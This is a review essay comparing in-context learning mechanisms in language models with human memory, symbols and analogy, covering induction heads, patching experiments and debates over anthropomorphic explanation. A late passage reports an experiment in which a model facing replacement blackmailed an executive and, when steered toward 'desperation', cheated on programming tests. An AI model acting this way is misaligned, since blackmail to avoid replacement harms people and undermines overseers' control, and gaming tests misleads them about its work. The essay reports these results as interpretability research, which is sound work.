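| 0.6 billion weights | 2.18 | −0.03 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| 1.7 billion | 3.30 | 0.14 | 1.72 | 1.58 |
| 4 billion | 5.40 | 0.35 | 2.87 | 2.52 |
| 8 billion | 6.74 | 1.05 | 3.90 | 2.85 |

When the labels were flipped, the 0.6-billion-parameter model had no preference because the two influences cancelled out. The 8-billion-parameter model followed the demonstrations, giving the flipped label nearly three times the probability of the ordinary one. Models of every size had readers, brakes and a working gate. In this family, the ability to follow flipped labels therefore grew through a gradual change in strength rather than the addition of a new kind of part.

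This result partly reconciles the earlier findings about flipped labels. Larger models followed flipped labels better, as Jerry Wei and colleagues had reported, but small models also used the demonstrations, as Kossen and colleagues had found. Gao and Gao link the improvement to the heads that suppress word meaning, because the total effect of those heads rose with model size. The readers also grew stronger, though, and we can't tell from four models in one family which change mattered more.

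Instruction tuning preserved much of the mechanism. When Gao and Gao kept only the 189 heads they had identified in the base version of Qwen3-4B, the instruction-tuned version retained 79 per cent of the demonstrations' influence. Both influences grew to more than 2.5 times their original size, reaching 7.30 nats for the demonstrations and 6.75 for word meaning. Because the two were nearly equal, the model was still close to undecided when the labels were exchanged.

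The same general procedure appeared in SmolLM3 and Llama. In Llama, 20 readers carried about half of the effect of changing the demonstrations' class, while in SmolLM3 they carried all of it. The gate was also weaker in Llama, which still produced a label in 67 per cent of prompts when no label repeated, compared with 10 per cent for Qwen. Disabling the repeat detectors changed the gate signal in all three models, but reduced the margin as expected only in Qwen.

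### Limits and failed predictions

The evidence covers a narrow kind of in-context learning. Most of the detailed experiments used short sentences, two classes, single-token labels and no more than 12 demonstrations. The main experiments used base models with three to four billion weights, and the largest model had eight billion. Gao and Gao did not study instructions or long answers, and they did not fully explain tasks with many classes. The models' failure to learn parity may also be specific to these models or prompts, since the larger models in de Wynter's experiments learned a parity task from strings of 0s and 1s.

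Some of Gao and Gao's predictions failed. They fitted the attention formula to prompts with 12 demonstrations, and it worked fairly well on prompts with one demonstration per class. For prompts with 18 demonstrations, they had set a target of a median error below 0.07, but the error was 0.15 in Qwen and 0.13 in Llama. The formula predicts that more matching labels will attract more attention in total, but in the longer prompts each head divided a nearly fixed amount of attention among them.

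Gao and Gao also predicted that disabling the seven late heads with the largest direct effects would lower a margin of 0.68 nats by 0.3 to 0.5. It lowered the margin by 0.16, and the uncertainty was too large to rule out no effect. They expected a search for further heads that matter with word labels to find at most ten in the last layers, but it found 37.

They had also expected the brakes' total effect to keep rising with model size, but it fell from 3.8 nats in the 4-billion-parameter model to 3.3 in the 8-billion one. They expected that adding the repeat signal at its normal strength would clearly raise the margin at every size, but it did not in the 4-billion model. They also predicted that instruction tuning would strengthen the influence of word meaning and leave the influence of the demonstrations unchanged, but both increased.

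Gao and Gao also tested why the brakes develop. If the brakes exist to correct a preference for recent labels, training on prompts with many demonstrations should strengthen them. Gao and Gao fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-4B on such prompts and another on prompts with few demonstrations. Disabling the brakes afterwards raised the margin by 1.32 nats in the first copy and 1.44 in the second, about the same as before the fine-tuning. Instead, the model had become about three times as dependent on its readers. It is still unclear what makes the brakes develop.

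## Internal mechanisms compared with human memory, symbols and arithmetic

Studies of a model's internals can also support a human parallel. Researchers have matched induction heads with a theory of how people recall lists, and have found attention heads that process something like algebraic variables. However, one model added two-digit numbers by a different method from the one it described. Similar mechanisms are better evidence of a shared procedure than matching answers are, but that evidence is weaker if very different systems would pass the same test.

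### A theory of how people recall lists

In a free-recall experiment, people study a list of words one at a time, then recall them in any order. After recalling one word, they tend to recall another that was close to it in the list, and more often a later word than an earlier one. The context maintenance and retrieval model (CMR) is an influential theory of episodic memory, the memory for particular experiences. It explains both tendencies with a "temporal context", a vector that blends recent words and changes gradually as new ones arrive:

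$$t_i = \rho\, t_{i-1} + \beta\, t_i^{\text{in}}$$

Here $t_i$ is the context vector after word $i$, and $t_i^{\text{in}}$ is the new word's contribution. The parameter $\beta$ sets how fast the context changes, and $\rho$ keeps the context vector's length at 1. The theory links each word with the context just before it. Recalling a word brings back that stored context and the word's own contribution to later contexts, and both act as cues for the next word.

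Suppose the list is "light, cat, apple, water, stone", $\beta$ is 0.6 and $\rho$ is 0.8, and someone has just recalled "apple". Ignoring any context left over from earlier recalls, the support for the other words is:

| Source of support | light | cat | water | stone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context stored with "apple" | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| "Apple" itself | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Combined, weighted 4 to 1 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.61 |

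The stored context supports the neighbours on both sides equally. "Apple" entered the context only after it appeared, so it supports only the later words. Together, they favour "water", the next word, and then "cat". With other settings, CMR recalls the whole list in order.

### Induction heads fitted to the theory

An induction head also moves on to the next item, because it copies whatever followed the current token earlier in the text. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (Ji-An, Benna and colleagues, 2024) showed that CMR's equations can be rewritten as two attention steps. The first uses the current word to find its earlier occurrence and retrieve the context stored there. The second uses that context to find the word that came next.

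This matches only one of two known designs for an induction head, in which the first head retrieves the position of the earlier occurrence. In the other design, which Olsson and colleagues described, the first head records at each token which token came before it. Ji-An and colleagues also acknowledge that it is unclear whether CMR describes the mechanism in larger transformers.

They also tested how well CMR describes the attention patterns of real heads. They gave 12 models a random list of 100 common words twice over. For each head, they measured the average attention score from a word's second appearance to the words around its first, from five places before to five places after. They then adjusted CMR's four settings to fit these 11 scores as closely as possible. The remaining error is

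$$d = \frac{1}{11}\sum_{\text{lag}=-5}^{5} \frac{(q_{\text{lag}} - a_{\text{lag}})^2}{\operatorname{Var}(a_{\text{lag}})}$$

where $a$ is the head's average score and $q$ is CMR's prediction. For the 20 strongest induction heads, the average error was 0.11, compared with 1.0 for a bell curve with the same number of settings. The fitted values of $\beta$ were also in a similar range to those for people. This is more impressive than the close fit alone, because CMR can also produce curves unlike people's. It fitted one head that attended mostly to the earlier copy of the current word, for example.

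The bell curve fits surprisingly poorly. If the variance in the formula is taken across the 11 positions, a flat line would score 1. For a head that favours the next word, a narrow bell curve centred on that word should do much better, so the researchers may not have found the best-fitting curve. CMR's low error still shows that it fits well, but the comparison does not show that a simpler description would fail.

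Disabling the 10 per cent of heads most like CMR generally reduced the models' ability to use earlier text more than disabling random heads did. Ji-An and colleagues point out that some other property of these heads might be responsible.

### A sharper peak than people show

The fitted curves describe attention scores before softmax, which turns differences between scores into ratios between weights. A difference of 5 points becomes a ratio of about 148 to 1, so a gentle slope in the scores can put nearly all the attention on one word. People's recall falls off more gradually. They are most likely to recall the next word, then the previous one, then the words two places away.

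Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, tested whether models' predictions follow the same pattern as human recall. They gave models 500 common words in random order, repeated one from the middle, and measured how likely each listed word was to come next. They averaged the results over 5,000 shuffles to remove the effect of meaning. They tested eight versions of four models. Five strongly favoured the word that had followed the repeated one, but showed little of people's preference for other nearby words. One Mistral version mostly predicted the repeated word again, and both Llama versions gave nearly equal probability to words across the list.

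Induction heads contributed to the peak. Disabling 100 of them in the instruction-tuned version of Mistral lowered the next word's probability from about 4 per cent to 1.4 per cent, while disabling 100 other heads raised it to 6.9 per cent. Bajaj and colleagues conclude that the sharp peak is specific to transformers and does not simply reproduce human memory. However, the models had to predict the next token, whereas people in free recall may choose any word. Someone who reread one word from a list and had to continue the sequence would probably also try to give the next word.

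Some resemblances to human memory also occur in models with different internal mechanisms. *Beyond Semantics* (2025), a memory paper that shares its short title with the maze study described earlier, cites research linking two human effects, better memory for the beginning and the end of a list, to state-space models as well as transformers. State-space models carry forward a running summary of the text and need no attention heads, so finding these effects in a model is weak evidence of how it retrieves words.

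### Heads that handle variables

Copying what came next is not enough for a prompt like this:

```
cup ^ sky ^ cup
lamp ^ river ^ lamp
shoe ^ moon ^
```

The answer is "shoe", because the first and third words match in each complete line. Psychologists call this an ABA pattern, and "cup, sky, sky" would be ABB. Neither "shoe" nor "moon" appears earlier, so an ordinary induction head has nothing to copy. Gary Marcus and colleagues tested seven-month-old infants on patterns like these in 1999, and other researchers cite the study as evidence that human thinking relies on symbols.

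Llama3-70B completed 95 per cent of such prompts correctly. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, traced its answers to three groups of attention heads:

| Heads | Layers | Effect in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | Early | Mark the second "cup" and second "lamp" as repeats of the first item |
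| Symbolic induction | Middle | Predict that the missing word is also the first item |
| Retrieval | Late | Find the first item in the last line and copy "shoe" |

For the patching test, Yang and colleagues paired each ABA prompt with an ABB prompt whose complete lines ended in the same words. In this example, the ABB prompt would contain "sky, cup, cup" and "river, lamp, lamp", followed by "moon, shoe". The right answer to both prompts is "shoe". But if the heads carry the role "second item" from the ABB prompt, patching them into the ABA prompt should produce "moon", which is wrong for both prompts. The patches shifted the model's scores in that direction, and copying the ABB prompt's answer can't explain the shift.

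Disabling the highest-scoring heads in any of the three groups quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to nearly zero. Disabling the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers had a similar effect only when almost all the heads in the model were disabled. These tests used few prompts (20 for patching and another 20 for disabling heads), but they support the idea that the model uses a procedure that works with roles as well as particular words. The middle group also overlapped strongly with the heads that produce function vectors (a correlation of 0.82) and hardly at all with ordinary induction heads (0.13).

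The roles were not completely abstract, because the heads' outputs also contained some information about the specific words. Yang and colleagues suggest this could explain why models reason better about some subjects than others. They propose that the brain may use similarly approximate symbols, because people's reasoning also depends on subject matter.

This matches a theory of human thinking rather than a measured human procedure. The infant experiment provides no evidence that people abstract a role, predict the next role and retrieve a word in three separate stages. The tests also require less than the word "symbol" suggests. The same heads could be described as passing along a position, "first" or "second", and then copying the word in that position. A computer scientist might call that a variable, but people do much more with symbols than complete two patterns of three words.

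### The same signs in a network without attention

Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch on the same kind of task to find out what produces these mechanisms (*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*). Taylor Webb had also worked on the Llama3-70B study. For their main measure, the "flip rate", they added the average difference in activations between ABB and ABA prompts to the activations for an ABA prompt, then checked whether the answer switched to the one ABB would require. They did the reverse for ABB prompts.

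With varied training data, transformers reached flip rates of 100 per cent, and a feed-forward network without attention did so in all five runs. The transformers developed symbol abstraction heads but not the other two groups of heads found in Llama3-70B. They applied the rule by rotating the representations of the two query words so that the output layer could use the correct one. Three kinds of network therefore solved ABA and ABB prompts, but they did not all apply the rule in the same way.

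A high flip rate shows that a network represents the rule in a form that works for new words and affects its answer, but not what procedure the network uses to apply the rule. The test was also less specific in the feed-forward network, where the researchers had to change the activations for the whole prompt rather than at one word.

Accurate answers were even less informative, since transformers trained on two rules with a vocabulary of 100 words solved the task but had a flip rate of only 5 per cent. Training on ten rules raised the flip rate to 95 per cent. Li and Webb conclude that varied data matters more than architecture. This partly supports a human parallel, since varied experience might lead brains and transformers to similar abstractions. But if a feed-forward network also develops these abstractions, they are not evidence that transformers and brains share any particular mechanism.

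In some of the experiment's training sets, certain words always played the A role and others always played B, and the researchers reversed these roles in the test. When every training word had a fixed role, transformers with small vocabularies failed, while those with larger vocabularies succeeded. People could be given the same training and test to compare them with the models.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

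The study of addition uses the basic prompt "calc: 36+59=", with no demonstrations, so it is not a study of few-shot learning. The model learned to add during training. The study is relevant here because the researchers could compare the model's internal procedure with its own explanation of how it added.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic had released in October 2024. They found two paths working in parallel:

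| Path | From the inputs | To the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate | A number near 36 plus a number near 60 | Near 92 |
| Last digit | A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 | Ends in 5 |

The two paths together give the right answer, 95, which is the number ending in 5 closest to 92. The last-digit path resembles the table of single-digit sums that many people memorise. The approximate path is less like the schoolbook method, which adds 6 and 9, carries the 1 and then adds the tens.

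The model also used the same components outside arithmetic problems. In a list of academic references, it had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began, gives 1995. When the researchers replaced the component for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 with the one for numbers ending in 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998, as expected, since 9 + 9 ends in 8.

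The researchers traced these paths in a replacement model, which swaps the original's feed-forward blocks for more interpretable parts. *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, reports that such a model matched the original's outputs in only about half of cases. Lindsey and colleagues also report that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are successes. The replacement model therefore supplies hypotheses, and interventions on Claude itself, such as the one that changed the year, provide stronger evidence.

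Knowing a model's procedure can help predict its mistakes. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) describes Quirke and Barez's analysis of a one-layer transformer that could add five-digit numbers but failed on rare sums such as 77778 + 22222, where a carry must pass through four digits. A person using the schoolbook method would repeat the same step for each digit, though they might still make a mistake.

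### What the model says about its method

When the researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59 to get 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. That method is correct, but Claude had not used it; the researchers traced the answer in this conversation too, and found the same parallel paths as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add through a separate process.

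A model's explanation of its own in-context learning could be wrong for the same reason. If a model labelled a restaurant comment "bar" and added that it had noticed the rule for complaints, it might only be writing what a person would write. The explanation would not show whether the model had formed a rule or copied the label from a similar comment.

A human-sounding account of how a model reached its answer can also be right. Claude completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and a person would explain this by saying that Dallas is in Texas. Lindsey and colleagues found that the model represented Texas as an intermediate step, alongside a more direct path from Dallas to Austin. When they replaced the features for Texas with those for California, the answer became "Sacramento".

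The addition result also comes from an answer Claude gave immediately. If it had written out the carrying steps first, it might have used the schoolbook method.

### A hypothesis about human memory

Comparisons with human cognition are most useful when they lead to new predictions about people or models. *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models* (Pink, Vo and colleagues, 2026) used models to develop a hypothesis about how people remember the order of events. In the study, 97 people who had recently finished Agatha Christie's *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd* saw pairs of 50-word passages and judged which passage in each pair came first. Two Llama models did the same task with the whole novel in their prompts.

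Both readers and models were more accurate when the passages were further apart. This alone is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because any imprecise record of position would make distant passages easier to order. People could also use the plot, since a murder comes before its solution. The models evidently didn't need the plot, because their accuracy hardly changed when the researchers shuffled the novel in blocks of four sentences and tested them on the new order.

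Pink and colleagues then found one attention head in each model that retrieved a signal for a passage's position when the passage appeared again. Removing that signal lowered accuracy by 10 to 15 per cent, to near the level of guessing. Strengthening it in the smaller model raised accuracy by up to 9 per cent. They propose that people may also judge order by recovering a signal of when something happened, as CMR's temporal context would allow, instead of working out the order from the plot.

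The models' success does not show that people do this. A transformer has effectively complete access to its earlier representations, while the readers had finished the novel up to 30 days before the test and had forgotten much of it. CMR's gradually changing context helps people partly because their memories are unreliable, so a model with a similar signal may have it for a different reason. The researchers considered a shuffled novel impractical for human readers, but a shuffled short story could test the hypothesis. If shuffling sharply reduced readers' accuracy, they would probably be relying on the plot in a way that the models were not.

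## The case for mechanistic explanation, and the replies

Some parallels between models and people have held up under testing and others have not. A more general argument is that no human analogy should be the main explanation of in-context learning. It has four steps:

1. A human analogy brings in predictions about the model that nobody has tested.
2. Different procedures can give the same answers, so right answers do not show that the analogy holds.
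3. Interventions inside the model can tell many of these procedures apart.
4. Mechanism should therefore carry the explanation of how the model reaches its answers.

There are serious replies to all four.

### What a human word brings with it

Saying that a model has "realised" that "bar" marks complaints suggests that it can explain this, remember it tomorrow and manage with one example of each label, as we would expect of a person who had realised it. But the model keeps nothing once the prompt is gone, and Qwen3-4B usually failed with one example of each label.

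In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) argues for more exact language. In one example, Alice asks Bob which country is south of Rwanda, then asks a program built on a language model the same question. Both reply "Burundi". Bob understands that Alice wants to know something, and he could check his answer in a book or ask someone else. The language model returns a likely continuation of the text. Shanahan accepts saying that the program "knows" the answer, but only as shorthand, just as people say that a phone thinks it is in the car park. Such shorthand is harmless while nobody takes it literally, but it is harder to avoid taking it literally when a system seems so human.

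Shanahan also considers it misleading to say that a few demonstrations teach a model to reason, and prefers to call what happens pattern completion:

```
brink, brank -> brunk
spliffy, splaffy -> spluffy
crick, crack ->
```

The most likely continuation is "cruck". "Pattern completion" is a safer description than "reasoning", but it explains less than it seems to, because any of the candidate procedures for the restaurant prompt, from forming a rule to copying a label, would complete the pattern.

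"Context-directed extrapolation" has the same weakness. Tayyar Madabushi, Torgbi and Bonial (2025), in *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*, propose it as a middle position between the view that models only produce likely text and the view that they have advanced reasoning like people's. They say a model extrapolates from its training data, and the prompt directs it to the relevant part. Their example is the prompt "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =", which a model completes with 12 because each answer in the prompt is one too high. They argue that a system producing only likely text would answer 11. However, 12 may well be the most likely continuation of the whole prompt, so the example rules out only a system that ignores the demonstrations.

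Their account predicts that models do worse on tasks further from their training data, which fits the results with reordered alphabets. But it does not specify the operations that turn 8 and 3 into 12. Their claim that models lack advanced reasoning relies heavily on failures of GPT-4 and older models, and those failures are poor evidence about current models.

Ibrahim and Cheng agree that human analogies bring in hidden assumptions, but they want researchers to use both anthropomorphic and non-anthropomorphic approaches. Chain-of-thought prompting, for example, is based on the assumption that a model should reason in words. Researchers who questioned this built a system that feeds the model's final internal vector back in as its next input without first turning it into a word. Ibrahim and Cheng also object that "hallucination", the usual term for false output, hides a likely cause, which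 is that the model works by predicting text.

This position is compatible with the first step of the argument, because an untested prediction weakens an explanation but can still be a good starting point for an experiment.

### Judging mental terms by their predictions

The second step assumes that a good explanation must identify the model's procedure. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" does not require this. Someone who takes this stance predicts what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and goals, and successful predictions justify treating it that way. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) contrasts this with the view that a belief requires an internal structure that represents its content. On Dennett's approach, such a structure might be enough for a belief but is not necessary.

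Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, based an experiment on the intentional stance. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, forecasting the results of social science experiments, and Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out who has a secret role. For each case, a model answered 16 separate prompts, giving a probability for some and a decision for others. If the model has something like a belief about the case, one number should predict all 16 answers.

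For example, three of the prompts might present the same decision in different ways. The first tells the model to act if the probability that a player is the werewolf is above 20 per cent. The second offers a bet that wins 4 points if the player is the werewolf and loses 1 point otherwise. The third penalizes missing a werewolf four times as heavily as a false accusation. A model with a belief of 30 per cent should act in all three cases, and one with a belief of 10 per cent should act in none.

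Let $z$ be the inferred degree of belief. Smolin and Wilder modelled the probability that the model acts in response to prompt $j$ as

$$\operatorname{logit} \Pr(a_j = 1 \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j \operatorname{logit}(z), \qquad \beta_j > 0$$

where $\operatorname{logit}(p)$ is $\ln\big(p/(1-p)\big)$. The constants $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ belong to the prompt and stay the same for every case. Because $\beta_j$ is positive, a stronger belief always makes the action more likely. The equation has to be this simple because, with enough freedom in the formula, a single number could encode any pattern of answers.

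Smolin and Wilder inferred $z$ from a model's probability answers and used it to predict the model's decisions, then inferred $z$ from the decisions and used it to predict the probability answers. For highly capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order roughly 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable. They were also less consistent across the three ways of presenting a decision, and often acted only at a higher probability when the decision was presented as a bet.

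This is good evidence that "belief" is a useful word for predicting what capable models do, but a simple risk calculator could pass the same test by working out one probability for each case and comparing it with the threshold in each prompt. Smolin and Wilder warn that models may implement beliefs differently from people, and accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that models have beliefs.

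Their experiment used no labelled demonstrations, but researchers could apply the same standard to the restaurant prompt. They could ask a model to label new comments, write its own "bar" comment and state what "bar" means, then check whether one inferred rule predicts all three responses. Any such belief would belong to the model together with its prompt. Smolin and Wilder found a similar dependence on context when they had two models reason about a case several times before giving a probability. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case depended on which reasoning text the model had written.

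Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, sets a stricter standard for using "belief" without caveats. In Shanahan's view, the word's original use is for creatures that find things out and change what they do. A simple chatbot asked whether a pot across the room is full of water cannot go and look. Shanahan thinks less caution is needed as systems gain vision, tools and bodies. Many current assistants can examine images, search the web and run code, so the caution applies less to them than to the chatbots of 2022. It still applies to a base model that only receives a list of restaurant comments.

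Some people do not think predictive success is enough. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) discusses the philosopher Jumbly Grindrod's argument that a model's words are about the world because the model maps its internal states to things outside it. The paper objects that this could be true even if the model does not do the mapping intentionally, and concludes that there is no strong evidence that language models have genuine intentionality.

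### What interventions add

A description can predict a model's answers but fail to predict what happens when someone changes the model. If we assume that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds like a person who carries the 1, we correctly predict that it will answer 95 to 36 + 59. That assumption gives us no reason to expect that replacing one component for adding last digits would also change a publication year the model predicts, but the account of the model's internal paths does.

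Gao and Gao also tested their account by building a small three-layer transformer that contained only the parts they had described, with weights set by hand rather than trained. When no label repeated, the readers put 67 per cent of their attention on the first token, and the margin for the right label was 0.24 nats. Adding the repeat signal moved attention away from that token and raised the margin to 0.73 nats. Disabling the writers reduced the margin to zero. The hand-built model shows that these parts are sufficient for the behaviour, but not that training would produce them. The explanation "the model noticed the rule" could not be tested this way, because it doesn't specify any parts to build.

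The main weakness of mechanistic explanations is their narrow scope. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that experiments have established the causal role of induction heads in models made only of attention heads, but that the mechanism is more complex in larger models. Gao and Gao's detailed account covers only simple labelling tasks.

Lampinen and colleagues point out that most theoretical and mechanistic research has concerned learning from labelled examples. They agree that this narrow case resembles some kinds of analogy, such as "Paris is to France as London is to what?", but show that it leaves out much of what language models do in context. Models also adapt to a role, such as that of a masterful French translator, and to explanations attached to the examples. They can continue a series of numbers, and sometimes do better after seeing practice problems without solutions.

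They suggest that all these abilities may come from ordinary language skills, such as working out what "it" means in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big". If so, the circuit for labelling comments may share parts with the circuits for other abilities or interfere with them. Until researchers trace more of these circuits, they will have to rely mostly on behavioural descriptions to explain anything beyond simple labelling tasks.

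### Metaphors on both sides

Mechanistic papers use metaphors too. Gao and Gao write about a "memory", "readers" and "brakes", but they define each term by an operation. A brake is a head that lowers the score of the most recent label, which anyone can check by disabling the head. The words can still mislead. "Memory" suggests something that outlasts the prompt, and "brake" suggests that the head developed to hold something back, an idea their fine-tuning test did not support.

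Researchers can define a psychological word in the same way. For Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions and recorded the pattern of activations that went with each emotion. They then strengthened or weakened some of these patterns in an early, unreleased version of the model.

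In one test, the model played an email assistant at a company and read that it was about to be replaced and that the executive responsible was having an affair. Without any intervention, it used blackmail in 22 per cent of runs across a set of similar scenarios. Adding the "desperate" pattern raised the rate, and adding the "calm" pattern lowered it. In programming tests, adding "desperate" also made the model cheat more, sometimes with no sign of emotion in its text.

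Anthropic concludes that anthropomorphic reasoning is essential for understanding these models' behaviour, but leaves open whether the models feel anything. The experiment justifies calling the pattern "desperate", because the word can be used to predict how the model will behave when the pattern is stronger. But most of the evidence comes from the interventions, so the result supports mechanistic research as much as the use of human vocabulary.

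It also matters whether a psychological word describes a language model or a character the model plays. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) recommend reasoning anthropomorphically about the Assistant, the character a model plays in conversation. They compare this to discussing the beliefs of a character in a story, and warn that attributing beliefs to the underlying language model may be fraught. A list of restaurant comments with arrows contains no such character, so their argument does not support saying that a base model realised what "bar" meant.

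### Denying an ability because it is not human

Interventions often show that a model's procedure differs from a person's. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for concluding from such a difference that the model cannot really do the task. They argue that competence depends on how general and flexible the procedure is, not on how human it is. Their example contrasts a model that has memorised a huge table of sums with one that has learned a general way to add, and the latter can add even if no person adds that way.

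By that standard, the models in Gao and Gao's study have a real but limited ability to learn labels from examples. Their lookup worked with new sentences and invented labels but failed when the labels depended on a word's third letter, a rule that a person could probably discover with some effort.

Millière and Rathkopf also warn against "auxiliary oversight", the assumption that a model fails because it lacks the ability being tested. In one study they cite, asking models which of two sentences was better English often made their grammar look worse than it was. Comparing the probabilities the models assigned to "every child has studied" and "every child have studied" often gave better results. In another case, people did better than models on sentences with several nested clauses, but only the people had been trained on the task. When a later experiment added a few examples to the prompt,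 the models did as well as people or better.

This defence could excuse any failure if it had no limits. Millière and Rathkopf's test is whether the failure comes from the parts that produce the model's successes or from somewhere else. In the dispute over reordered alphabets, they think difficulty with counting might explain the models' errors. They argue that looking inside the model is the most direct way to settle such a question. Their warning therefore supports the third step of the argument, although they direct it at people who are too quick to dismiss models.

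### People are mechanisms too

The fourth step goes too far if it means that a mechanistic explanation must replace a cognitive one. People are mechanisms too, and a complete description of the neurons someone used to solve a letter-string puzzle would not show that they had failed to reason by analogy.

Part of the difficulty is that "mechanistic" has two meanings. *The New Associationism* (2026) uses it narrowly, to mean a network's units, connections and training algorithm, but notes that others use it for everything internal that contributes to behaviour. It proposes studying the problems that systems learn to solve and the abstract form of their learning procedures, because biological minds might share them. "Find earlier comments of the same class and copy their label" is a mechanistic explanation in the broad sense, and a brain could in principle follow the same procedure with entirely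 different parts.

A more modest version of the argument is still sound. A claim about how a model reaches its answers needs evidence from inside the model, whether it uses engineering or psychological terms. A claim that people do the same thing also needs evidence about people.

### Testing the claim that a model reasons by analogy

The first task is to name the human process exactly. Here it is analogy in Gentner's sense, which means carrying over a relation. This leads to a prediction that some rival procedures do not share. It can be tested with a prompt like this one:

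```
cat, dog -> foo
sheep, elephant -> foo
rabbit, mouse -> bar
giraffe, horse -> bar
dog, cat ->
```

The label is "foo" when the second animal is larger and "bar" when the first is larger. A model that carries over this relation should answer "bar", while one that copies the label of the line with the most words in common should answer "foo". No size cut-off for just one of the animals fits all four lines, so the model has to compare the two. The experiment would need many such prompts with different relations, because a single right answer could be luck.

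People should then answer the same items under the same conditions, with one query each. If many people also chose "foo", the model's answer would not be evidence that it differs from them.

A model that formed an explicit rule about size would also answer "bar", so the next step is to intervene on the model's activations. The query should now be a pair of animals absent from the demonstrations, such as "pig, goose". Researchers would save the activations from a second prompt that ends in "goose, pig", then patch them into the first prompt, one group of heads at a time. If a patch moves the answer from "bar" towards "foo", those heads may carry the relation. As a control, they would patch in activations from a pair with the original relation, such as "goat, hen", which should leave the answer unchanged.

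Further activation patching at the demonstrations could show whether the model matches the query with particular earlier pairs, as an analogy requires, or combines all the pairs into one rule. The researchers should then claim no more than these results support.

### One sentence at three strengths

Researchers have carried out parts of this procedure for prompts like the restaurant one. The table shows three versions of the sentence "The model labels comments by analogy", each making a claim of a different strength.

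| Strength | Sentence | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | After a few labelled comments, the model usually gives a new comment the right label. | The models' answers |
| Medium | The model finds earlier comments of the same class and copies their label. | Gao and Gao's interventions |
| Strong | The model labels comments by mapping relations, as a person would. | No direct evidence |

The medium sentence is justified if it specifies the models and the kind of task, since the detailed evidence comes from three small models choosing between two labels. The strong sentence goes beyond the evidence about models, because Gao and Gao found a procedure that matches classes and does not require the model to map relations. Supporting the strong sentence would also require evidence about people, who may not use analogy for this task either.
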